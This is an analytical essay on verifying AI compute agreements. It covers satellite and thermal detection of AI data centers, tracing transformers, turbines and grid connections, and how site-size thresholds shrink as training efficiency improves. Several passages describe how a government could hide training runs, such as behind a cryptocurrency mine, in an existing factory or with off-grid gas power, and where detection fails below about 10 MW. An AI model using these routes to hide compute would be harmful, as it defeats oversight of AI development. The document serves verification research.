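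A government could also hide AI training behind an existing electrical load. Military bases and weapons laboratories can draw a lot of power for reasons that no government will explain to a foreign inspector. Industrial sites that aren't secret offer cover too. A 500 MW cryptocurrency mine, the size of America's largest, could power about 385,000 H100s. The owner would have to refit the cooling and the network to replace the mining machines with AI chips, but could then reach 10^27 FLOP in about 75 days. The site's monthly electricity use might hardly change.

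## Data centers seen from satellites and aircraft

Foreign satellites can photograph a government's buildings even if it withholds its electricity records. Epoch AI runs a well-documented public project that studies AI data centers using commercial satellite images and public documents, so an intelligence agency with its own satellites could presumably do better.

### How Epoch AI finds a site

Most of the searches in Epoch AI's *Methodology* begin with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. The researchers turn to satellite images only once they have a rough location. For example, they learned from the *New York Times* about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They then searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found some buildings that might be data centers, and matched them to an Amazon site they had already identified in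 Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

From above, a data center is a large, flat-roofed box that could be a warehouse. Epoch AI tells the two apart by a combination of three features:

- Cooling units with fans on top stand on the roof or beside the walls, because modern AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment no longer fits inside.
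- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of identical rectangles along the building.
- A substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray slab covered with equipment, but in China a building often encloses it.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained image analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, adds that a building of this size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

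Cooling can also help separate AI data centers from ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land for three zones on the same day. Two later had enough cooling for AI chips and the third did not. Cooling can't show what the chips are for, so *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies on Huawei's documents, which describe servers meant for both training and running models.

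The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel, which is enough to see that land has been cleared or a roof finished. Epoch AI needs commercial images at about 30 centimeters per pixel to count the fans on a cooling unit, and recent ones can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

Air quality permits provide some of the information missing from the images. American owners normally need one for diesel generators, which pollute the air, and the application lists the generators' number and power. Owners often buy enough backup power to run the whole site, so the researchers can use the generators' total capacity as a second estimate of its peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, because some have much less backup power than they need to run the whole site.

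### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to its power capacity. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

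IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than that equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

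At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under a standard conversion.

Few estimates will be that close. According to the product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates where Epoch AI had them, and Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Those figures probably overstate the model's accuracy slightly, since the researchers had adjusted it to fit some of the same reference data.

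Power estimates based on cooling equipment also assume that analysts have identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model produced an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

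The last step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (server power per chip × IT overhead)

Epoch AI uses an IT overhead factor of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers. With that overhead and 1.3 kW per H100, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run at most about 67,000 H100s, though it may be running fewer. Epoch AI estimates that these sites use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average.

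Satellite images can't show which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI sometimes knows the type from company statements, but usually infers it from who owns the building and which chips that company was acquiring about three months before the site opened. A comparison of Abilene and Horinger with two more Chinese campuses, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, shows that the choice of chip type makes a large difference.

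| Site | IT power | Estimated compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's campus has almost exactly the same power as Huawei's but well under half the compute, because it believes Alibaba's campus runs H20s. Abilene has more than six times as much compute per megawatt as Alibaba's campus. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pilz and Heim argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all hard to determine from satellite images. Epoch AI has since made a lot of progress in estimating power capacity, but much less in determining the number and type of chips.

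Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips are a kind of chip record, so imagery analysis that relies on them doesn't replace chip records. Without these estimates, inspectors would have to assume that every building held the most efficient chips its owner could have obtained. That would give a safe upper limit on a site's compute, but for a campus like Alibaba's the limit could be several times too high.

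### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the estimated share had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The gap between finding buildings and tracing chips to their owners has therefore narrowed a great deal in a year.

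Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes big ones, so many of the missing chips may be in places where it never looked. The 46 percent figure is therefore not a detection rate. Epoch AI says that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. A month-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 MW on H100s, well within the range that the search covers worst. Estimating how much the search missed also requires chip records, because Epoch AI gets the world total from chip sales.

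Coverage of China is limited. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from Epoch AI's data, includes three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The three Chinese campuses in the table together hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

Some of the difficulty comes from the written sources rather than the imagery. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports tracking more than 1,000 data centers in China with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. According to the paper, most of the primary sources are in Chinese, several of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed, and earlier estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. The count covers data centers in general, so it doesn't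 show where the AI chips are, but it suggests that a determined search could find many more Chinese sites than Epoch AI lists.

Finding a building doesn't always reveal who is responsible for it. Epoch AI says only that the chips at the VNET campus are "possibly" ByteDance's. Even in the United States, AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud providers under arrangements that are often secret. To verify an agreement that binds developers, inspectors would need to know who was using a site as well as who owned it.

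### Checking what owners say

Images are more useful when inspectors know where a site is and want to check its owner's statements. The Federation of American Scientists tried this on two sites, one under construction and one in operation.

Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it, so the announcement was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and by late August the metal frame was at best nearly done. The Federation's analyst notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's schedule also slipped, from a first promise that the site would be operating by the third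 quarter of 2025 to an April statement that the initial phase would end in December 2026.

Khazna's statements made its site look further along than it was. A government breaking an agreement would instead want its site to look smaller or less advanced than it was. Images could expose that too, if the extra halls or cooling units were outdoors.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This is close to what a treaty inspector would hope for, because someone outside the site counted more turbines than the limit allowed and the owner backed down. But whoever commissioned the flight already knew where to look and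 was free to fly there. The Federation's analyst thinks the turbines could also have been counted from satellite images.

Estimates of the site's power were rougher. Because the local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW, the analyst could infer another 150 MW for a newer substation of about the same size. This matched what xAI had requested from the utility. The count of cooling equipment gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. An estimate this rough could catch an owner who declared 50 MW, but not one who declared 250 MW.

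Imagery has also contradicted claims about the capacity of xAI's second Memphis site. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling there (*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). By late November, Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 946 MW.

### Searching without a tip

Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists both studied sites that nobody was trying to hide. The owners issued press releases, filed for permits and put their cooling equipment in plain view. Without the press releases and permits, Epoch AI would have lacked most of its starting points.

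The Federation's analyst doubts that satellite images are suited to finding unknown data centers, since the buildings may look too generic to recognize. Cost is a smaller problem. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the analyst's price range, one set of images covering all of China would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that or use its own satellites, but people would have to examine images of 9.6 million square kilometers and repeat the work every few months.

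Software might help find data centers in overhead images. The Federation's analyst describes automatic detection as mostly conceptual so far, but it has had at least one small test, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten use this test as their main evidence on how small a site satellite surveillance can find. By their account, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

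Cooling plausibly explains the difference. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, while the equipment on a 1 MW site looks like that of a hotel or supermarket.

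However, the sample is too small to establish a detection limit. A classifier with an even chance of recognizing each small site would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. None of the four had a capacity between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score on large sites is stronger evidence the more sites were tested, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the number. A classifier that misses one large site in ten would still find all of them about 35 percent of the time in a test of ten sites, but only 4 percent of the time in a test of thirty. They also don't report a false-alarm rate, which a search of thousands of buildings would depend on. They warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

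### Measuring heat

An ordinary photograph shows what equipment a site has, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether that equipment is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked in front of one building, and colored smears on the cooling fans. The smears appear when the fans are spinning because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment.

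Thermal cameras detect the heat that data centers give off. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. One of Google's 5.5-meter fans would cover one or two pixels in an image, so an analyst could see which groups of cooling units were warm but not count the fans. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images can reveal a site's startup days or weeks before the owner announces it, and show which parts of a substation are carrying power. The article is marketing material from two months before the launch, and it gives no error rates.

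SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* gives a more concrete example, though it also comes from a vendor and the images were taken by drone. A 50 MW building had a reported start date of October 2025. Photographs showed cooling units installed across the whole roof, but thermal images showed that the units were uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. Someone with only the photographs might have counted it as working capacity. SynMax, which also monitored the site by satellite, had not yet classified the building as complete.

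A chip turns a watt of electricity into a watt of heat whether it is training a model, answering users' questions or mining cryptocurrency, so a thermal image cannot show which of these it is doing and is at best a less precise electricity meter. SatVu's own showcase is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company hopes a future group of satellites will pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Images that frequent might show demand rising and falling over the day at a site that serves users, but not the rhythm of a training run, which repeats about once a second.

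Inspectors could use a thermal image to independently check a utility's claim that a building is empty or idle.

### How much warning construction gives

Satellites can photograph a data center during construction, whereas a power meter registers a training run only after it has begun. The amount of warning depends on how long construction takes. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Sites in Epoch AI's original database took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of capacity, and xAI expected to need only 12 months for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Everlyn and colleagues report that builders in China can put up 100 MW in 12 months.

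On those figures, an inspector who noticed the start of construction would have at least a year's warning, though work at that stage could be for any kind of project. The earliest image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, shows two construction yards and some storage units, five months before Khazna announced it was building a data center. The Federation's analyst divides construction into eight stages, from clearing the site to commissioning. The cooling equipment and substation that make a data center recognizable come in the seventh.

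The Horinger campus shows roughly how much time remains once a building looks finished. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. It had looked structurally complete in an image from February 2025, three and a half months before Epoch AI saw its fans turning. Another building on the campus looked almost complete in May 2026 and was running by mid-August. For a building it had not yet confirmed was running, Epoch AI also allowed three months to install the servers. An inspector who waited for a finished data center would therefore have had about three months, though the gaps between images make this estimate imprecise. That is short, but far longer than the roughly three days that 10,000 H100s need for a run of 10^24 FLOP at normal utilization.

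Much of this time can pass between images. Epoch AI's page on Alibaba's Zhangbei campus lists two high-resolution images, the later from December 2025, so the estimate may miss anything Alibaba has added since. Free Sentinel-2 images would show a new building sooner, but not how many fans it has. A government serious about an agreement would presumably photograph suspicious sites far more often than a nonprofit can.

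Satellite companies archive their images, so inspectors who learn of a site late can still work out when construction began. If an image shows the foundations before the roof went on, they may also be able to estimate how many rows of server racks the building holds.

Most of these construction times start from bare land. An owner who moves AI chips into an existing factory or warehouse can skip clearing land and building a frame and roof. The only visible construction would be new power and cooling equipment, and a building that already had enough of both might not change on the outside.

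## Tracking transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and grid connections

An owner who installs AI chips in an old factory may still have to buy transformers, generators and chillers. Manufacturers keep sales records for this equipment, so inspectors could try to trace it from the manufacturer onward, as they would trace chips. Baker and colleagues separate the search for hidden data centers from checks on how known ones are used, and sales records would mainly help with the search.

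Whether tracking this equipment works depends on how few companies make it, how much of it goes to AI, and what a data center's owner could use instead. One advantage over tracking chips is that companies order some of this equipment years before a site opens.

### Large power transformers

Long-distance lines carry electricity at voltages too high for a data center to use. A transformer at the receiving end has to lower the voltage (Fortune, 2024). Buyers of large transformers waited 7 to 14 months before the pandemic, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for the industry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) now puts the wait at two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp. The highest-capacity units can take four years, according to PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

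Most of these orders are unrelated to AI. ESS News reports that American demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, more than twice the rise for substation transformers. According to the newsletter Briefs, data centers made up 10 percent of sales at Prolec GE, a large manufacturer, in 2024, and the company expected 20 percent in 2025. The share is probably still rising. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast that the American market for data centers' electrical equipment will grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030.

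Transformer manufacturing is less concentrated than chipmaking. Parallel's *Global Power Transformer Market (≥10 MVA)* reports that the five biggest makers of large units hold nearly half the market and the top ten hold over 70 percent, but the report is machine-written and a weak source. China has big transformer makers, such as TBEA and China XD. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that some of the electrical technologies in data centers depend on critical inputs from a few producers, "notably China". A foreign coalition would therefore have little leverage over China's supply.

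Manufacturers build large transformers to order and know each one's capacity and buyer, but the buyer is often a utility rather than a data center owner. According to Power Magazine, utilities now buy transformers early to compete for big new customers. A transformer may therefore leave the factory before anyone has decided which site it will supply. Megaproject reports that companies are also reserving factory capacity and moving to standardized designs. Standard designs make it easier to move a transformer between projects, which makes the original order less informative.

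### Gas turbines

Of all this equipment, heavy-duty gas turbines have the supply chain most like that of AI chips. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have taken about 90 percent of orders since 2015, according to Argus Media. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company had orders and reservations for 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 GW, with a wait of about three years, and Mitsubishi's at 32 to 35 GW.

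It is hard to say how many of these turbines will power AI. In May 2025, the head of GE Vernova's gas business called data centers "one of the smaller slivers" of demand, and the company linked about a third of its 21 GW of reservations to them, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). By November 2026, data center operators were 20 percent of its roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). That figure counts customers rather than gigawatts, and it presumably leaves out utilities that buy turbines to sell power to data centers.

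Inspectors could realistically follow individual turbines, because a register would need to list only a few hundred machines a year, compared with millions of chips. GE Vernova took orders for 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 aeroderivative ones (smaller machines based on jet engines) in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

Maintenance records could be more useful than sales records. *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants* (Martos, 2024) notes that GE had about 1,700 gas turbines under long-term service agreements, with an average of ten years remaining. Customers generally pay by use, for example by the hour, so the manufacturer knows where many turbines are and how much they run. A government could avoid this monitoring by going without a service contract, particularly if it needed the turbine for only a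 few months.

China still depends partly on foreign designs for gas turbines. In 2024, GE Vernova and its Chinese joint venture supplied 39 percent of the turbines for gas plants under construction there, and Mitsubishi's Chinese partner, Dongfang, supplied nearly 25 percent. But the joint ventures have factories in China, and Siemens Energy agreed in 2019 to cooperate with a Chinese state power company that wanted to develop its own heavy-duty turbine. China also gets most of its electricity from sources other than gas, mainly coal.

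### Cooling equipment

In a modern AI data center, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries their heat away. According to Epoch AI, the liquid passes this heat to water, and a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then moves it outdoors. Some chillers blow air over their coils, while others send the heat to a tower where water evaporates.

Chillers and cooling towers are poor evidence of AI because so many other buildings use them. Epoch AI estimates that air conditioning uses about 12 percent of American electricity and AI data centers about 1 percent. Carrier, Trane, Daikin and Johnson Controls all sell large chillers, and China makes more air conditioners than any other country. The critical bottlenecks that currentclimatedp lists from the IEA's report are transformers, gas turbines and high-end memory, not cooling equipment. This suggests that owners can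 order cooling equipment later, so the order gives less warning.

The parts closest to the chips are more specific to AI. Ordinary data centers can manage with fans and air conditioning, so a large order for liquid-cooling plates suggests either AI or a scientific supercomputer. But the plates are small pieces of metal that a government could make in an ordinary workshop.

### Applications to connect to the grid

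A company that wants tens of megawatts from the grid must first apply for a connection. The application gives a location, an amount of power and a date, so it reveals more about a project than a transformer order does. It also comes early, because the grid company may have to build a substation or new lines. Since each grid company normally has a monopoly in its area, inspectors would need records from only a few organizations in each country.

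Many applications for grid connections never lead to a working site. Particle News' *IEA Says the Age of Electricity Has Arrived* puts the projects waiting for connections worldwide at more than 2,500 GW. A 100 MW application would be 0.004 percent of that. The IEA says data center owners often request more power than they need at first, so an inspector who finds a site using half of what it requested can't conclude that the rest is going to a secret site.

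American grid operators publish lists of power plants waiting to connect, but they usually keep requests from large customers confidential. In China, applications to connect would go to the same state-owned grid companies that hold the meter records. An owner who takes over an industrial site that already has enough power may not have to apply.

### How the equipment compares with chips

| Item | Supply | Share going to data centers | Alternatives | Time from order to opening |
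|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | One company makes most of the processors | Nearly all | Poor | Up to two years, if the wait for memory is a guide |
| Large transformers | Five makers have about half the market | About 20% at one maker | Several smaller units, used units | Two to four years |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | Three makers take about 90% of orders | About a third of one maker's reservations in 2025 | Engines, small turbines, the grid | Three to five years or more |
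| Chillers and towers | Many makers | Small | Many | Probably less than two years |
| Grid connections | Usually one company per area | Varies by region | On-site generation, an existing connection | Usually longer than for transformers |

The supply of heavy-duty turbines is nearly as concentrated as that of chips, and turbines give more warning, but a data center can use grid power instead. A grid connection is harder to avoid for an owner without a power plant. Chips are the only item in the table that goes mostly to data centers.

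### Power generated on site

A data center that generates all its own electricity, usually by burning gas, doesn't need a grid connection and doesn't appear in a utility's meter readings, but its owner has to buy more equipment. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center's demand, so a 100 MW site would need 130 to 170 MW.

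A site that generates 100 MW from gas at 40 percent efficiency needs about 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day. That normally requires a pipeline, which the gas company will meter. Inspectors who lose access to the electricity records could therefore ask for the gas records, though in China the government would control these too.

Owners usually need environmental permits as well. Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* describes an air quality permit for an off-grid gas plant in west Texas meant to supply data centers. The research firm BloombergNEF used permits, news reports and company announcements to find 115 projects worldwide with 114 GW of planned on-site gas power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

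The public record is unclear even for companies with nothing to hide. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centers, while Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 189 GW of gas plants meant mainly for them. The counts differ in date and definition. More than half of the capacity in Martos's count has no named manufacturer for its turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter has no start year. Only 16.9 GW was under construction.

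Most lawful data centers will probably remain on the grid. Only 2 GW of on-site gas power was operating at data centers worldwide in March 2026, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW by 2030. After allowing for spare capacity, that could supply roughly 9 to 21 GW of demand. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW, so on-site gas would supply at most about a fifth of that demand. A government hiding a site could still choose to power it with on-site gas.

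### What a 100 MW site would have to order

Suppose a 100 MW data center is due to open in January 2030. After cooling and other overheads, it could run about 50,000 H100s, which would perform 10^25 FLOP in six days. The quantities below are rough, and the dates assume that today's waiting times continue.

| Order | Rough quantity | When to order | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100 MW | Before the transformers | Factories, mines, rail operators |
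| Large transformers | Two, each able to carry the full load | January 2026 to January 2028 | Utilities, power plants, smelters |
| Cooling | Three towers like those at Google's Omaha building, or about 40 air-cooled chillers of 2 MW each | Probably 2028 or 2029 | Hospitals, offices, factories |
| Gas turbines, if the site is off the grid | Three or four of 52 MW | January 2025 to January 2027 | Utilities, oil and gas companies |

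The owner might also want about 40 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each for backup. Epoch AI found 238 emergency generators in the plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier. A secret training site could leave out the generators, since a developer who regularly saves copies of the model loses only a little work in a power cut.

If building the site takes 18 to 30 months, construction would begin between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The transformers could be ordered more than a year before that, when satellite images would still show an empty field. If inspectors recognized what the order was for, they would have far more time to act than the roughly three months between the building looking finished and starting to operate.

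A data center's orders for electrical equipment are hard to recognize among everyone else's. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6 percent in 2026, driven by industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centers. Since 950 TWh will be around 3 percent of the world total in 2030, growth at that rate adds 900 to 1,000 TWh a year, and data centers account for only about a tenth of that. The rest equals nearly a thousand new 100 MW loads every year. Much of this growth is in homes and cars rather than at large sites, but utilities still need transformers to serve it and to replace old ones. If paperwork could rule out 95 percent of a thousand suspicious orders a year, inspectors would still have 50 sites to visit.

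An off-grid site would stand out more, but still not much. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, according to S&P Global (2026). The example's 130 to 170 MW would be about one part in 800 of that.

### Using supplier records to find hidden sites

The best argument for tracking this equipment is its physical size. Smugglers have moved AI chips a few dozen at a time, but a transformer or turbine that weighs a hundred tons or more has to travel on special trucks or rail cars, and several companies will have a record of the trip. The site also can't run without the equipment, however well the owner has hidden the chips.

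Unlike chip records, these records can't put a useful upper limit on the size of a hidden site. If inspectors subtracted the transformers at declared data centers from the world total, the remainder would still include those in most of the world's electricity grid, which is far too many to show how large a hidden site could be.

A transformer register would also have to go back much further than a chip register, since the most advanced AI chips are only a few years old. EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* (2025) reports that more than half of the distribution transformers (the smaller kind near customers) in use in the United States are over thirty years old. A buyer could obtain old equipment like this secondhand, and today's manufacturers may not know where it is.

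Supplier records look more useful once inspectors suspect a particular building. A real warehouse has little reason to buy two 100 MW transformers and 40 large chillers. If different front companies placed the orders, records from several suppliers could connect them to the same address. The records would work less well against a site disguised as a cryptocurrency mine, which needs much the same electrical equipment. They would also have to come from suppliers outside the suspected government's control, and China can buy most of this equipment at home.

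The long warning may not last either, because it comes mainly from a shortage. GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly turbine output from 20 GW to 30 GW by 2030, according to Jaffe. An agreement that stopped companies from building AI data centers would also reduce orders and shorten the wait. Demand for turbines has collapsed before, and Martos recalls that profits at GE's power business fell by 45 percent in 2017. If the wait for a transformer went back to 7 to 14 months, owners could order one after construction had begun.

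### Withholding equipment

Governments could also deny a country or company the equipment. This could slow the growth of computing capacity, though it would not show inspectors where a hidden site was. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value.

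Governments have intervened in the turbine industry before. Martos notes that GE Vernova had to abandon a joint venture in Russia in 2023 and that expanded sanctions affected its service contracts. In July 2024, the German government blocked the sale of a gas turbine business to a Chinese company on security grounds. A coalition might also be able to control the supply of turbine parts. *Gas-Fired Power Plants*, a trade article, traces the current turbine shortage mainly to a few highly specialized parts suppliers.

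The shortage is also a rough test of how developers would respond to such a ban. Unable to get turbines quickly, they turned to reciprocating engines, which work like the engine in a truck or ship and are much faster to make and install. Engine capacity in American plans to power data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW, nearly a quarter of the total planned capacity. Many of those projects may never go ahead, but developers clearly see engines as a substitute. A ban on turbines alone would therefore probably cause developers some delay and expense but not stop them.

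The IEA says that equipment bottlenecks have made the fastest forecasts of the industry's near-term growth less likely, but AI data centers still used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Data centers can outbid other buyers for power equipment because it costs far less than their chips and servers, so higher prices would affect other buyers first. The head of Siemens Energy said that so many turbines were going to data centers and to the United States that other customers had postponed their decisions.

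To withhold equipment only from AI projects, a government would have to know which orders were for AI. Withholding it from a whole country would also hurt hospitals, factories and households. Neither policy would affect sites that already have power, and a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s needs only 13 MW for the servers, or about 20 MW with cooling and other overheads.

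## What happens to physical signals when training runs shrink or spread out

Power use, cooling equipment and construction become harder to notice as a site gets smaller. Smaller sites are also becoming more useful, because developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability and are getting better at dividing one training run among many sites.

### How small a site inspectors can find

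Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcing an agreement into three jobs: preventing forbidden training at known sites, making sure new chips go only to known sites, and finding existing chips at hidden sites. For each job they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold or site size below which a method stops working. The table gives their results for hidden sites, assuming about 1 kW per H100.

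| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody disguises the site | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors can't be sure |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same, on a smaller scale | Mostly detectable | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
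| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | Nothing distinctive outside | Nothing distinctive outside |

Cooling explains most of this pattern. Cooling towers reveal a 10 MW data center, but they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but these buildings contain 19 percent of the floor space and include many hospitals and hotels. A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of commercial buildings.

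Other kinds of evidence also get weaker, because a small site employs fewer people and attracts less public attention. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, even from underground, but they have to be near the building. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they aren't a practical way to find hidden sites across a whole country.

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on Clymer's small test of satellite images, which can't establish the smallest site anyone could detect. The economics of cooling towers are a separate reason to expect detection to get harder at around 10 MW.

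At the speeds used earlier, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in a month and 1,000 reach 10^24. Searching for undisguised sites might therefore be enough to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP against a violator who wants to finish quickly, but probably not a limit of 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less certain about disguised sites and say they have not investigated active concealment enough.

### How fast the necessary compute is falling

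If better training methods let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with 10^24 FLOP, a limit of 10^25 FLOP no longer prevents it. Governments then have to lower the limit, and inspectors have to find smaller sites.

Estimates of how fast this is happening differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still bases its baseline partly on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. That estimate used data from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023.

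Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They first combined scores from 38 tests into a single ability score for each model. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Two of the families imply a factor of 4 or 5, while the third implies 20.

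MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress more directly. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Each line rests on only a few models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the same approach has occasionally given absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold annual fall. Overall, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, while Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold.

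If the length of the run stays the same, the necessary cluster shrinks from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents in log(10) / log(annual reduction factor) years. This takes 2.3 years at 2.7-fold a year and one year at 10-fold.

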